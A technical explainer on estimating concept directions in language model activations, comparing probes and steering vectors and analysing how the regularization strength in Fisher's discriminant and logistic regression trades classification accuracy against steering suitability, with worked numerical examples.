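# Choosing regularization for concept directions when classification accuracy and stability conflict

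## What is a concept direction, and why do detection and control ask different things of it?

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a neural network's internal states that researchers treat as representing a concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. Engineers use it mainly to detect the concept, by measuring how far the network's state lies along the vector, or to control what the network does, by pushing the state along the vector. For both uses, they must estimate the vector from a limited set of examples, and the result depends largely on a setting called the regularization strength. They usually choose the strength that gives the best detector, but since 2024 several groups have found that the best detector can be mediocre for control.

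### From text to a direction

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation or hidden state. In Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, this vector contains 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and everything the model computes afterwards depends on the result, so changing the vector at a middle layer can change the words the model produces.

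Researchers look for concept directions because of the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that features correspond to straight lines through activation space. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) used what is now the usual method. They ran texts with and without a concept through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and fitted a linear classifier to predict from the activation whether the text had the concept. For each concept, such as humour or creativity, they used 512 examples, half with the concept and half without, and held out a quarter for testing. The classifier has one weight for each entry of the activation, and this list of weights, scaled to length one, is a concept direction.

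The labels determine what the vector represents, which is sometimes not what was intended. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and positive and negative Yelp reviews. For a third concept, "unknown", it labels factual questions by whether a model gave at least one correct answer in six tries. Abstentions made up 68 to 92% of the "unknown" class across the three models, so the direction mainly separates questions a model will decline from questions it will get right, which is not quite the same as separating what it doesn't know from what it knows. Contrastive pairs help prevent some of these mismatches. In the pairs that *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) takes from earlier work, both texts contain the same multiple-choice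 question and differ only in the answer letter at the end.

### Reading a score, pushing an activation

A probe is a linear classifier on activations. It multiplies each entry of the activation h by the matching entry of the direction w and adds up the products, which gives the score w·h. If the score passes a threshold, the probe reports the concept as present. The attraction is cost. As Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the model has computed its activations anyway, so the only extra expense is the probe itself, whereas a second language model of similar ability, set to watch the first, could double the bill. (They use "probe" more widely than here, for small neural networks too. Only a linear probe yields a single direction that someone could also steer with.)

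Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe of this general kind in live use. The probe screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic using Claude's internal activations and escalates anything it flags as cyberattack-related to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The outputs of the probe and the classifier together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

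Steering replaces h with h + a·w while the model runs, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Here w is called the steering vector, and the number a sets how strongly it is applied. Implementations differ in where they add the vector and how they scale it. Im and Li describe adding it at all generated tokens as common practice. Sadeghi and Becker start at the last token of the prompt and multiply the added vector by the length of h, so that the same value of a causes the same relative disturbance whether a model's activations are large or small. The average variance of an activation entry, for example, is about 0.01 in the LLaMA model they tested and 4,000 to 7,000 in Google's Gemma.

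Laboratories also steer models, mostly in research and testing. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* took the difference in activity between responses that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and responses that do not, then injected the resulting vector to see whether the model's behaviour changed as expected. Anthropic has also used steering in safety evaluation. According to a passage from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, Anthropic inhibited internal vectors related to evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, and measured the effect on alignment evaluations.

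A vector that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer a model's output well, and the vector's own probe score cannot show whether it does. If w has length one, adding a·w to an activation h changes the probe score from w·h to w·(h + a·w) = w·h + a. The score rises by exactly a for any unit vector used as its own probe, even a random one, so a steering vector always succeeds by that measure. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) computed the push each activation needed to bring the probe's estimated probability to 0.9999 or 0.0001, and they report a success rate of 1.000 in all eight combinations of dataset and direction. They add that success on the probe's own scale does not guarantee good output, and they had a language model judge generated texts separately.

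Detection requires that the scores of the two groups of texts overlap as little as possible. A direction can achieve this by using anything that correlates with the concept in the data, or by cancelling variation that would otherwise blur the scores. Control requires that shifting an activation along the direction makes the later layers produce the intended behaviour without changing other behaviour. Statisticians have long distinguished a filter, such as a probe, which is chosen to best read a signal out of measurements, from the pattern of changes the signal produces in those measurements.

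### Three ways to estimate the vector

The simplest estimator is the mean difference, Δμ, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. It does not account for how widely the activations scatter around each average. Contrastive activation addition, a standard steering method, uses the same vector up to scale.

Fisher's linear discriminant accounts for the scatter within each class. The within-class covariance, Σ_W, is a matrix of how much each entry of the activation varies among examples with the same label and how each pair of entries varies together. Fisher's direction, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. It maximizes the variance of the score between classes relative to the variance within them. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score separates them better. If activations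 scatter equally in every direction, Fisher's direction points along the mean difference, Δμ.

Logistic regression iteratively adjusts the weights w and an offset b so that the predicted probability of the concept, an S-shaped function of w·h + b, matches the labels. A penalty proportional to the squared length of w can be added to favor smaller weights. When this penalty is heavy, the weights stay close to zero and the fitted direction is close to the mean difference of the regression's input features.

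### Why nobody gets to skip regularization

Σ_W has as many rows and columns as the activation has entries, and labelled examples are scarce by comparison. Sadeghi and Becker had 2,000 Yelp reviews and held out half, leaving 1,000 to estimate Σ_W. After subtracting the two class averages, 1,000 examples can vary in at most 998 independent directions. LLaMA's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,098 independent directions. Fisher's formula uses the inverse of Σ_W, which doesn't exist here because computing it would mean dividing by those zero variances.

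The usual fix is to add a positive number λ, the regularization strength, to every variance before inverting. The resulting direction, scaled to length one, is the regularized discriminant direction w_λ, which moves toward the mean difference as λ grows.

Logistic regression is also affected by this shortage. When there are no more examples than dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate them without error, even if the labels are random, so perfect accuracy on the training data is not evidence that the classifier has found the concept. The separating direction is also not unique. In the Yelp case, at least 3,096 independent directions are at right angles to every training activation, and adding any amount of them to w leaves every training score unchanged. The training data therefore can't determine that part of w, but it matters a great deal when someone adds w to an activation.

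The fit also needs a penalty to have a finite solution when the classes can be separated. As Gao and colleagues point out, once w and b separate the classes, doubling both always lowers the unpenalized loss further. Omitting the penalty is still a choice, because the result then depends on how the software searches and when it stops. Im and Li, who ran their classifier for 1,000 steps, observe that the first step from zero points close to the ideal steering vector in their simplified example and that later steps can move away from it, especially when samples are few.

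### What there is to measure

Held-out accuracy and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, both measure detection. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct labels on examples not used in the fit, and it depends on the threshold. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

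Directional stability measures how consistent the vector itself is when the training examples change. Gao and colleagues drop a random 20% of the examples, estimate the direction again, and repeat this 20 times. They then average the absolute cosine between every pair of directions. A value of 1 means that all the directions lie on the same axis, while unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions score close to 0. The test is somewhat lenient because any two of the reduced training sets share about four fifths of their examples. Directions estimated from independently collected datasets would presumably agree less.

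The steering effect is the change in the target behaviour that a steering vector causes. The behaviour measured depends on the concept. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker measure the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they measure the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words. Im and Li use the probability of the answer letter that matches the target behaviour, and they use a grade from GPT-4 for free-form replies.

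A large enough push will change almost anything, so the steering effect means little without the side effect, which is the change that the same push causes on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker measure the side effect by running the model on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia with and without steering, then averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-token distributions. This divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They compare all directions at the same side effect, so that no direction scores better just because the push was stronger. The comparison is fair but incomplete, as they acknowledge, because two pushes that disturb neutral sentences equally may still disturb the task at hand to different degrees. Von Rütte and colleagues had earlier addressed the same problem with a score that weighs success in bringing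 out the concept against the loss of fluency in the generated text.

### Choosing λ by a test of reading

Gao and colleagues use the name probe-then-steer for the common practice of fitting a probe, taking its weight vector, and adding that vector to the model's activations. They want the probe to be accurate, have a stable direction, and require little computation, but they choose the penalty λ by accuracy alone. For each layer and concept, they try a range of values for λ, keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, and measure stability afterwards.

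Choosing λ by held-out accuracy is standard in most of machine learning, and it is sensible for a detector. But held-out accuracy only measures how well w classifies activations that the model produced by itself. A steering vector changes the activations, and its success depends on how the later layers process the changed ones. Ordinary held-out data, however much there is, does not measure that directly.

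Accuracy can also be too similar across methods to help choose between them. Gao and colleagues compared five estimation methods in a small Qwen model, including the plain mean difference and two versions of penalized logistic regression. On a dataset of true and false statements about cities, all five scored between 99.4% and 99.7% at the best layer. Differences that small give little reason to prefer one vector to another, even though the vectors may differ greatly.

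Von Rütte and colleagues noticed early that, across the concepts they studied, the probes with the best detection accuracy were not necessarily the best for guiding the model's output, although previous work on truthfulness had suggested they would be. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that nobody should reuse a probe direction for steering without checking how well it steers.

There are two separate explanations for such failures. One is target mismatch, where the best direction for detection would differ from the best direction for control even with unlimited data. The other is sampling noise, where a small training set makes the estimate of either direction inaccurate, an error that more examples would reduce.

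## What does regularization do to an estimated discriminant direction?

Regularization is meant to reduce sampling noise by pulling an estimate toward a simpler target that varies less across small samples. For a concept direction, that target is usually the mean difference Δμ. Raising λ therefore reduces the noise from inverting a poorly estimated covariance, and it also changes the vector being estimated. An experiment that varies λ mixes these two effects, but the algebra separates them fairly cleanly.

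### Why a biased estimate can be the better one

Suppose someone measures p quantities once each, with noise of variance σ² in every measurement. The obvious estimate of the true values is the list of measurements, X, which is unbiased and has an expected total squared error of pσ². Multiplying every measurement by the same factor c, a little below 1, reduces the error from noise to c²pσ², but it also makes the estimates too small on average, which adds (1 − c)² times the squared length of the true vector. Some shrinkage always helps, because near c = 1 the noise term falls in proportion to 1 − c, while the bias term grows only with its square. However, the best c depends on the length of the true vector, which is unknown.

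*A Bayesian Framework for Regularized Estimation in Multivariate Models* (Kalina, 2025) presents James and Stein's 1961 estimator, which multiplies X by 1 − (p − 2)σ²/‖X‖², where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared measurements. With three or more quantities, its expected total error is lower than that of X whatever the true values are. This guarantee covers only the total, so the error for a particular quantity can increase.

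Shrinking every entry of a steering vector by the same factor has no effect once the vector is scaled to length one. Regularization changes the vector's direction only if it shrinks some components more than others, which in discriminant analysis happens through the covariance matrix.

### Too much spread in the sample covariance

The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. In a sample, the large eigenvalues come out too large and the small ones too small. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, explain this using a result from matrix algebra that the eigenvectors are the set of perpendicular axes along which the variances differ most. Computing them from a sample therefore selects the axes along which that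 sample varies most and least, and chance contributes to both extremes.

The distortion is large even with plenty of data. If every true variance is 1, the Marčenko–Pastur formula puts the sample eigenvalues between (1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))², where p is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. With four examples per dimension, they range from 0.25 to 2.25. Fisher's formula divides by these eigenvalues, so two directions that should get equal weight can get weights that differ by a factor of nine. At the Yelp ratio of 4,096 dimensions to 1,000 examples, the nonzero sample eigenvalues would lie between roughly 1 and 9.

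*Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (Friedman, 1988) shows how errors in the estimated eigenvalues affect a classifier. The discriminant score divides the squared distance along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the score depends most on the smallest eigenvalues, which the sample underestimates. Most of the variance in the estimated scores then comes from directions in which the sample happened to vary little. The distortion is worst when the true variances are nearly equal.

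Stein proposed keeping the eigenvectors of the sample covariance matrix while raising its small eigenvalues and lowering its large ones, as Ledoit and Wolf (2018) describe. Ledoit and Wolf's 2004 estimator does this simply, by taking a weighted average of the sample covariance and a target matrix that has the average variance τ in every direction. If a is the squared distance between the true covariance and the target, and b is the expected squared error of the sample covariance, then the best weight on the target is b/(a + b). The resulting expected squared error is ab/(a + b), which is lower than either a or b, and is half of each when they are equal.

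The shrunken eigenvalues are even closer together than the true ones. The extra shrinkage helps because the sample eigenvectors are wrong too, and assigning an extreme variance to the wrong axis adds error even when the variance itself is correct.

### Friedman's version, and what it optimizes

Friedman's 1989 method has two settings. One blends each class's covariance with the covariance pooled over classes. The other, γ, shrinks the result toward its average eigenvalue times the identity matrix, the same target that Ledoit and Wolf later used. With full pooling, the method is Fisher's linear discriminant when γ = 0. When γ = 1, it assigns each example to the class with the nearest mean, and the weight vector is Δμ. The directions w_λ use full pooling and lie between these two cases.

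Friedman chose both settings by cross-validation. For each of 25 to 50 pairs of values, the procedure classifies every training example with a rule fitted on all the others, then keeps the pair with the fewest mistakes. Earlier statisticians had corrected sample eigenvalues by minimizing various measures of error in the eigenvalues themselves. Friedman counted classification mistakes instead because, he argued, none of those measures was related to misclassification.

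Kalina's experiments support the objection. One used the activity of 38,590 gene transcripts in 46 heart attack patients and 49 controls, and the other used 100 simulated examples with 1,000 variables. In both, classification was more accurate when cross-validation set the regularization strength than when Ledoit and Wolf's formula did. Kalina attributes this to the small samples and to the fact that the formula ignores any shrinkage of the class means. But the formula also minimizes error in the estimated covariance matrix rather than classification error. Similarly, the best strength for classification may not be the best for steering.

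### The formula, one eigenvector at a time

Write v_k for the eigenvectors of Σ_W and e_k for the variances along them. The mean difference is the sum of its components along these directions, Δμ = d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ + …, where d_k = v_k·Δμ. Multiplying v_k by Σ_W only stretches it by the factor e_k. Adding λI raises the factor to e_k + λ, and the inverse matrix divides by that factor. Hence

(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ = [d₁/(e₁ + λ)]v₁ + [d₂/(e₂ + λ)]v₂ + …

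and w_λ is this vector scaled to length one. Components with variances far below λ all have nearly the same divisor, so they keep the proportions they have in Δμ. Components with variances far above λ have nearly the same divisor as in Fisher's formula, and they stay small.

A made-up two-dimensional example shows how far regularization can turn the vector. The variances are 1.9 and 0.1, so τ = 1, and the mean difference has components 3 and 1. The table assumes that the classes are Gaussian and that their means and covariance are known exactly.

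| λ/τ | γ | w_λ | Cosine with Δμ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher) | 0 | (0.16, 0.99) | 0.46 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | (0.29, 0.96) | 0.58 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.50 | (0.75, 0.66) | 0.92 | 0.974 |
| 10 | 0.91 | (0.93, 0.37) | 0.999 | 0.958 |
| ∞ (mean difference) | 1 | (0.95, 0.32) | 1 | 0.956 |

Fisher's direction points almost entirely along the low-variance second axis, although the first axis accounts for three quarters of the difference between the class means, measured by summing absolute entries. From the top row to the bottom, the direction turns by 63 degrees while the AUROC falls by only 0.04. This example has no sampling noise, so more data would not bring the directions in those two rows closer together.

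The γ column gives the same strength on Friedman's scale. Sadeghi and Becker show that Σ_W + λI is proportional to (1 − γ)Σ_W + γτI when γ = λ/(λ + τ), so both give the same discriminant direction. Σ_W and the target τI get equal weight at λ = τ. Almost all the weight is on Σ_W at λ = τ/1000 and on the target at λ = 1000τ. Ledoit and Wolf's optimal weight, γ = b/(a + b), corresponds to λ/τ = b/a, the error of the sample covariance divided by the true spread of the variances. If the goal is a good covariance matrix, λ should therefore be larger when the sample is noisier or the true variances are more equal.

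### What lies at the two ends

As λ grows, every divisor e_k + λ approaches λ and the direction approaches Δμ. The λ needed to get close to Δμ depends on the largest variances, because at λ = 100τ a direction with a variance of 100τ still has about twice the divisor of a low-variance one. The average τ can also be misleading when examples are scarce, since it includes the dimensions with no sample variance. In the Yelp case, the 998 directions that have any variance average about 4.1τ. At λ = τ, the divisor for an average one of them is 5.1τ, compared with τ for the directions with no sample variance.

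As λ goes to zero, the regularized direction approaches Fisher's direction if Σ_W is invertible. With fewer examples than dimensions, it instead approaches the part of Δμ at right angles to all the within-class deviations, which are the differences between the training examples and their class means. This is because multiplying the vector by λ leaves its direction unchanged but turns each component into d_k·λ/(e_k + λ), which goes to zero where e_k is positive and stays at d_k where e_k is zero.

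Along this direction, every training example has the same score as its class mean, because its deviation from the mean adds nothing to the score. Ahn and Marron (2010) studied vectors with this property in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*. Infinitely many vectors project the training data onto two values, one per class, and the maximal data piling direction is the one with the widest gap between them. It is also the small-λ limit of w_λ. The gap along a unit vector w is w·Δμ, and among vectors orthogonal to all the deviations, the gap is largest along the projection of Δμ onto the subspace they form.

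The data-piling direction can classify new data well, even though data piling looks like overfitting. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) examines data piling in high-dimension, low-sample-size (HDLSS) data as an instance of benign overfitting, in which a rule fits its training data perfectly and still predicts well. However, the piling direction is a poor approximation of Fisher's discriminant, which uses Δμ in every dimension and weights each component by the true variance. In the Yelp case, the piling direction drops Δμ from all 998 dimensions in which the reviews varied within a class and keeps it unweighted in the other 3,098, where the variances are zero only because there were too few reviews. Sadeghi and Becker make the same point about the small-λ end of their own family, so a poor steering result there would not be evidence against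 the true Fisher direction.

### Standardizing the features moves the endpoint

Most people who train probes use logistic regression rather than this formula. *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (Mai and Liao, 2020) gives equations that connect the two. Least squares on labels of +1 and −1, with a penalty on the squared weights, gives a vector proportional to the regularized discriminant at every λ, provided the classes are balanced and the features are centred. Logistic regression matches the discriminant only when the penalty is heavy. Its fitted weights are proportional to a sum over examples, each weighted by its label and the slope of the loss at its score. A heavy penalty keeps all the scores near zero, where the slope is the same for every example, so the sum reduces to the mean difference.

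However, practitioners commonly standardize features before fitting, by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation s_j. Heavily penalized weights are then proportional to the standardized mean difference, Δμ_j/s_j. Using them on raw activations requires dividing by s_j again, so the endpoint is Δμ_j/s_j², which can be far from Δμ. If two entries have equal mean differences but standard deviations of 1 and 10, the second gets a hundredth of the weight of the first, and the cosine with Δμ is 0.71.

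This is nearly the independence rule, or naive Bayes classifier, which ignores all correlations and weights each feature by its mean difference divided by its within-class variance. The s_j used in ordinary standardization also includes the gap between the classes, but that makes little difference when the classes overlap heavily on each entry. The rule has a good record as a classifier. In *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, `naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, Bickel and Levina (2004) proved that under broad conditions it greatly outperforms Fisher's rule when the number of variables grows faster than the number of observations.

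Standardizing the features also changes the rest of the family of regularized directions. If D is the diagonal matrix of the s_j², the regularized discriminant on standardized features, mapped back to raw activation space, is (Σ_W + λD)⁻¹Δμ. The regularization target now has the observed variances instead of equal variances. Fisher's direction stays the same when Σ_W is invertible, because D drops out at λ = 0. When Σ_W is singular, the direction at very small λ still piles the training data, but it is a different vector and no longer has the widest gap for its length in raw activation space. Two papers that both report "strong regularization" may therefore have used quite different directions, and readers would need the preprocessing code to tell.

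Steering along a vector fitted in standardized coordinates is equivalent to pushing raw activations along that vector with each entry multiplied by s_j. The fitted entry Δμ_j/s_j therefore becomes Δμ_j, the mean difference. Converting the same vector into weights for classifying raw activations instead divides each entry by s_j, which gives Δμ_j/s_j². Each conversion is correct for its own purpose. Adding the fitted weights to raw activations without converting them pushes along a third direction, Δμ_j/s_j.

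The direction reached at full shrinkage depends on the target. In Kalina's experiments, the best classifier in both datasets shrank the covariance toward a matrix in which all variables correlate positively with one another. Full shrinkage toward that matrix gives the direction obtained by subtracting most of the average entry of Δμ from each entry. The simulated data had this same correlation structure, which no doubt helped.

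### What classification error depends on

Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, calculated the error of regularized discriminant analysis when p and n grow together at a fixed ratio. Their classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance Σ. They write δ for half the mean difference and assume that its entries are independent random draws, so that the class difference is spread thinly over all the features. The best possible weights are Σ⁻¹δ. If these give an error rate of Φ(−M), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and M the margin, then an estimate w has an error rate close to Φ(−M·c). Here c is a cosine between w and the best weights u = Σ⁻¹δ, computed with products weighted by the covariance:

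c = wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw · uᵀΣu)

Suppose the best achievable error is 1%. A weighted cosine of 0.9 raises it to 1.8%, and a cosine of 0.7 to 5.2%.

The weighting matters a great deal for steering, because an error in w lowers accuracy only in proportion to how much the activations vary along it, while a steering vector adds the error to the activations at full size. Take a unit vector w whose scores have a within-class variance of 1, and add to it a perpendicular unit vector along which the activations have a variance of 0.01, no class difference and no correlation with the first score. The margin falls by half a percent, which is too little for an ordinary test set to detect. But the ordinary cosine between the old vector and the new one is 0.71, and half the squared length of any push along the new one is in a direction unrelated to the concept.

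When all features are uncorrelated with equal variance, Dobriban and Wager can split the loss into two factors, one from estimating the means and one from estimating the covariance. With as many examples as dimensions, estimating the covariance multiplies the cosine by about 0.43 at λ = 0.01τ, 0.68 at 0.1τ and 0.92 at τ, and this factor approaches 1 as λ goes to infinity. Estimating the means multiplies the cosine by α/√(α² + p/n) regardless of λ, where α² is the expected squared length of δ. At the Yelp ratio of about 4.1 dimensions per example, with α = 2 in units of the standard deviation, this second factor is 0.70, so even the plain mean difference can be rather noisy.

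Their formulas for the two ends show why Fisher's rule did worse than simpler rules in high dimensions. With the same uncorrelated features and α = 2, the best possible error is 2.3%. When the number of examples per dimension falls from 2 to 1.1, the error of Fisher's rule rises from 9.1% to 29%, while that of the mean difference rises only from 3.0% to 3.6%. However, Fan and Fan warn that the independence rule can do no better than guessing when it uses all the features, because small errors in the estimated class means accumulate over thousands of dimensions.

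Fisher's rule does worst when features are uncorrelated, because estimating the covariance adds error and there is no structure to exploit. In another simulation, Dobriban and Wager used 500 examples with 500 features whose correlation decayed with distance. Unregularized discriminant analysis did poorly. When the correlation was strong, a small positive λ did quite well, while large values missed most of the possible improvement. The best λ depends on all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Two covariance matrices with the same best possible error and similar ratios of largest to smallest eigenvalue gave very different error rates. In one of their correlated examples, the λ that gave the best accuracy increased as the class difference became stronger, the opposite of what happens in ridge regression. A λ that worked for one layer or concept is therefore only weak evidence of what will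 work for another.

### The inaccuracy principle and its limits

Dobriban and Wager also analysed ridge regression, which predicts a continuous outcome by least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. They assume random true weights with expected squared length α², and noise of variance 1 in the outcome. When p/n = 1, the prediction error multiplied by the squared estimation error of the weights is at least α², whatever the correlations among the features, and ridge regression with the best λ attains this bound. They call this an "inaccuracy principle". For example, if α² = 4, a prediction error of 1.25, close to the minimum of 1, implies a squared estimation error of at least 3.2, compared with 4 from setting all the weights to zero.

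Strongly correlated features contain nearly the same information. Many weight vectors then predict almost equally well, and the data don't determine which one is the true one.

The estimation error is the distance to the true regression weights, which correspond to Σ⁻¹δ in classification, not the distance to the mean difference. Knowing these weights exactly would give a perfect filter, but the principle doesn't establish whether adding that filter to an activation produces the intended behaviour, so it doesn't prove that good probes make bad steering vectors.

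It compares datasets with different correlations, so it also doesn't describe a trade-off that one could manage with λ. Liu and Dobriban (2019) note in *Ridge Regression* that, for a given dataset under the same random-weights model, ridge regression with the right λ is optimal for any quadratic loss if the weights and noise are Gaussian. Prediction error and estimation error are both quadratic, so one value of λ minimizes both. In this setting, at least, tuning for prediction is also the right way to recover the weights.

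Cross-validation slightly overestimates that value. Liu and Dobriban show that splitting the data into K parts makes the chosen λ too large by a factor of K/(K − 1), because each fit uses fewer examples than the final one. With five parts, multiplying the chosen λ by 0.8 corrects the bias. On a dataset of songs, the correction lowered a test error of about 0.85 by 0.00024, which is negligible compared with the effect of changing λ by several powers of ten.

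### Bias relative to what?

Mai and Liao separate bias from variance for a whole class of penalized classifiers, including logistic regression. (Gao and colleagues develop a theory of this kind for the logistic probe in *RAPTOR*.) For two Gaussian classes with means ±μ and shared covariance C, they prove that the fitted weights behave like

(λI + θC)⁻¹(ημ + noise)

in high dimensions, where θ and η are numbers that depend on the loss function and the data. Apart from the noise, this is the regularized discriminant direction again, with an effective strength of λ/θ. A logistic probe thus points on average along some member of the same family. Among the losses they consider, squared error has the least noise for a given effective strength, so under these assumptions a well-tuned regularized discriminant classifies at least as accurately as a well-tuned logistic probe.

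The ratio λ/θ controls what Mai and Liao call directional bias, the deviation from the best classifier, C⁻¹μ. This bias is zero without a penalty and normally grows as the direction approaches the mean difference. That definition is right for detection. If the target is the mean difference instead, the same formula shows that light regularization causes bias and heavy regularization removes it. The two targets coincide only when μ is an eigenvector of C, for instance when all variances are equal and there are no correlations. Then a larger λ reduces noise without adding bias, and accuracy is best in the limit of infinite λ.

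The size of the random term relative to η is never below √(p/n), about 2 in the Yelp case, and it reaches this minimum as λ goes to infinity. A moderate λ can still give a vector that varies less from sample to sample than the mean difference Δμ, if a few of the directions where activations vary most are unrelated to the concept. The random term has covariance proportional to C, so it is largest in the directions where activations vary most. A large λ gives these directions their full weight, while a moderate λ suppresses them along with their noise.

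## Why can the best classifier point away from the concept?

For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the most accurate probe is Fisher's direction, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. Even with unlimited labelled examples, and so no sampling error in the class averages or Σ_W, it usually points in a different direction from Δμ, the direction in which the average activation moves when the concept is present. A good classifier has to respond to the concept but not to other variation, which often requires putting weight on entries of the activation that are unrelated to the concept.

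### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier because they train classifiers on brain recordings and then inspect the weights to find where in the brain a process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The weights are equal in size even though the second sensor records none of the signal.

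Haufe and colleagues use "filter" for a weight vector that extracts a signal, and "pattern" for a vector that gives the signal's strength and sign in each sensor. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). A steering vector should presumably resemble the pattern, since adding it is meant to imitate the concept's effect on an activation.

The best classifier can even give an uninformative channel more weight than an informative one. In another of their examples, the class averages differ only in the first of two channels, but the channels' noise is correlated, and the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The second channel alone has a correlation of 0.04 with the class label, but including it raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92.

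They also simulated 64 channels in a square grid, with the signal in the two left-hand corners and a much stronger distractor in the two upper corners. Across 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each, the weights of an unregularized classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. A penalty on the squared weights, with its strength set by cross-validation, raised this to 0.76. The covariances between the channels and the label, which for two classes are proportional to the mean difference, had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the true pattern. All the classifiers put large weights on the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. They did so consistently across datasets, whereas sampling noise would have produced different errors each time.

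### The optimal filter's pattern is the mean difference

Haufe and colleagues give a formula that turns any filter w into its pattern. Up to scale, the pattern is Σ_h·w, where Σ_h is the covariance of all the activations with both classes pooled. Each entry of Σ_h·w is the covariance between one entry of the activation and the score w·h. They prove that only this pattern, correctly scaled, leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the score when the pattern times the score is subtracted from the activation.

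For Fisher's direction, the result takes two lines. If a share π of the examples has the concept, the pooled covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the class averages:

Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ

Multiplying the first term by Σ_W⁻¹Δμ gives back Δμ. Multiplying the second gives Δμ times a number, so that

Σ_h·Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = [1 + π(1 − π)·ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ]·Δμ

The bracket is positive, so the pattern points exactly along the mean difference, Δμ. Fisher's direction and Δμ therefore belong to the same signal. Fisher's direction is the best one for reading the signal, and Δμ is the direction in which it appears in the activations. Sadeghi and Becker use this identity to explain why the two ends of their family of directions could suit different tasks.

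### A worked example

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the class means differ by (2, 0), so only the first coordinate contains the concept. Both coordinates have a within-class variance of 1, and their within-class correlation is 0.9. We know the means and the covariance exactly.

| λ | Direction (before scaling) | AUROC | Cosine with Δμ | Change in the second coordinate when a push raises the first by 2 |
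|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (2, −0.9) | 0.99 | 0.91 | −0.9 |
| 0 (Fisher) | (1, −0.9) | 0.999 | 0.74 | −1.8 |

The first coordinate alone separates the class averages by two standard deviations. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so subtracting 0.9 times it from the first leaves the difference between the class averages unchanged. The subtraction also cancels most of the noise the two coordinates share, which reduces the variance of the score from 1 to 0.19. The class averages are then 4.6 standard deviations apart.

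The subtraction causes a problem for steering. Suppose we start from the average activation without the concept, (0, 0), and steer until the first coordinate reaches 2. Steering along the mean difference leads to (2, 0), the average activation with the concept, while steering along Fisher's direction leads to (2, −1.8). If the second coordinate represented formality, steering along Fisher's direction would also make the text much less formal. The activation (2, −1.8) is also unnatural because the two coordinates normally rise and fall together within a class. It is 4.1 standard deviations from the concept average after accounting for that correlation. Fisher's probe still gives it a score of 3.62, compared with 2 for the average activation with the concept.

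Choosing λ by held-out accuracy would give λ = 0 here, which is correct for a detector. If the target is the pattern, the best λ is infinite, because shrinkage toward the mean difference Δμ removes bias instead of adding it. Tuning for accuracy then optimizes λ for the wrong target, and more data can make the result worse. With few examples, cross-validation often favours a fairly large λ because it suppresses sampling noise, which also keeps the direction close to Δμ. As the sample grows, the selected λ tends to fall and the direction moves further from Δμ.

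Tuning a probe for accuracy and then converting it into a pattern with Σ_h recovers the direction of Δμ exactly only if the filter is unregularized. Haufe and colleagues note that the equivalence fails under regularization. With equally many examples in each class, the filter for λ = 1 converts to (3.19, 0.9), which has a cosine of 0.96 with Δμ. Using Δμ itself as the filter gives a cosine of only 0.91. These filters leave some of the shared noise in the score, and the converted pattern then includes that noise as if it were part of the concept. Computing the mean difference directly avoids this problem.

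### Image models with inserted concepts

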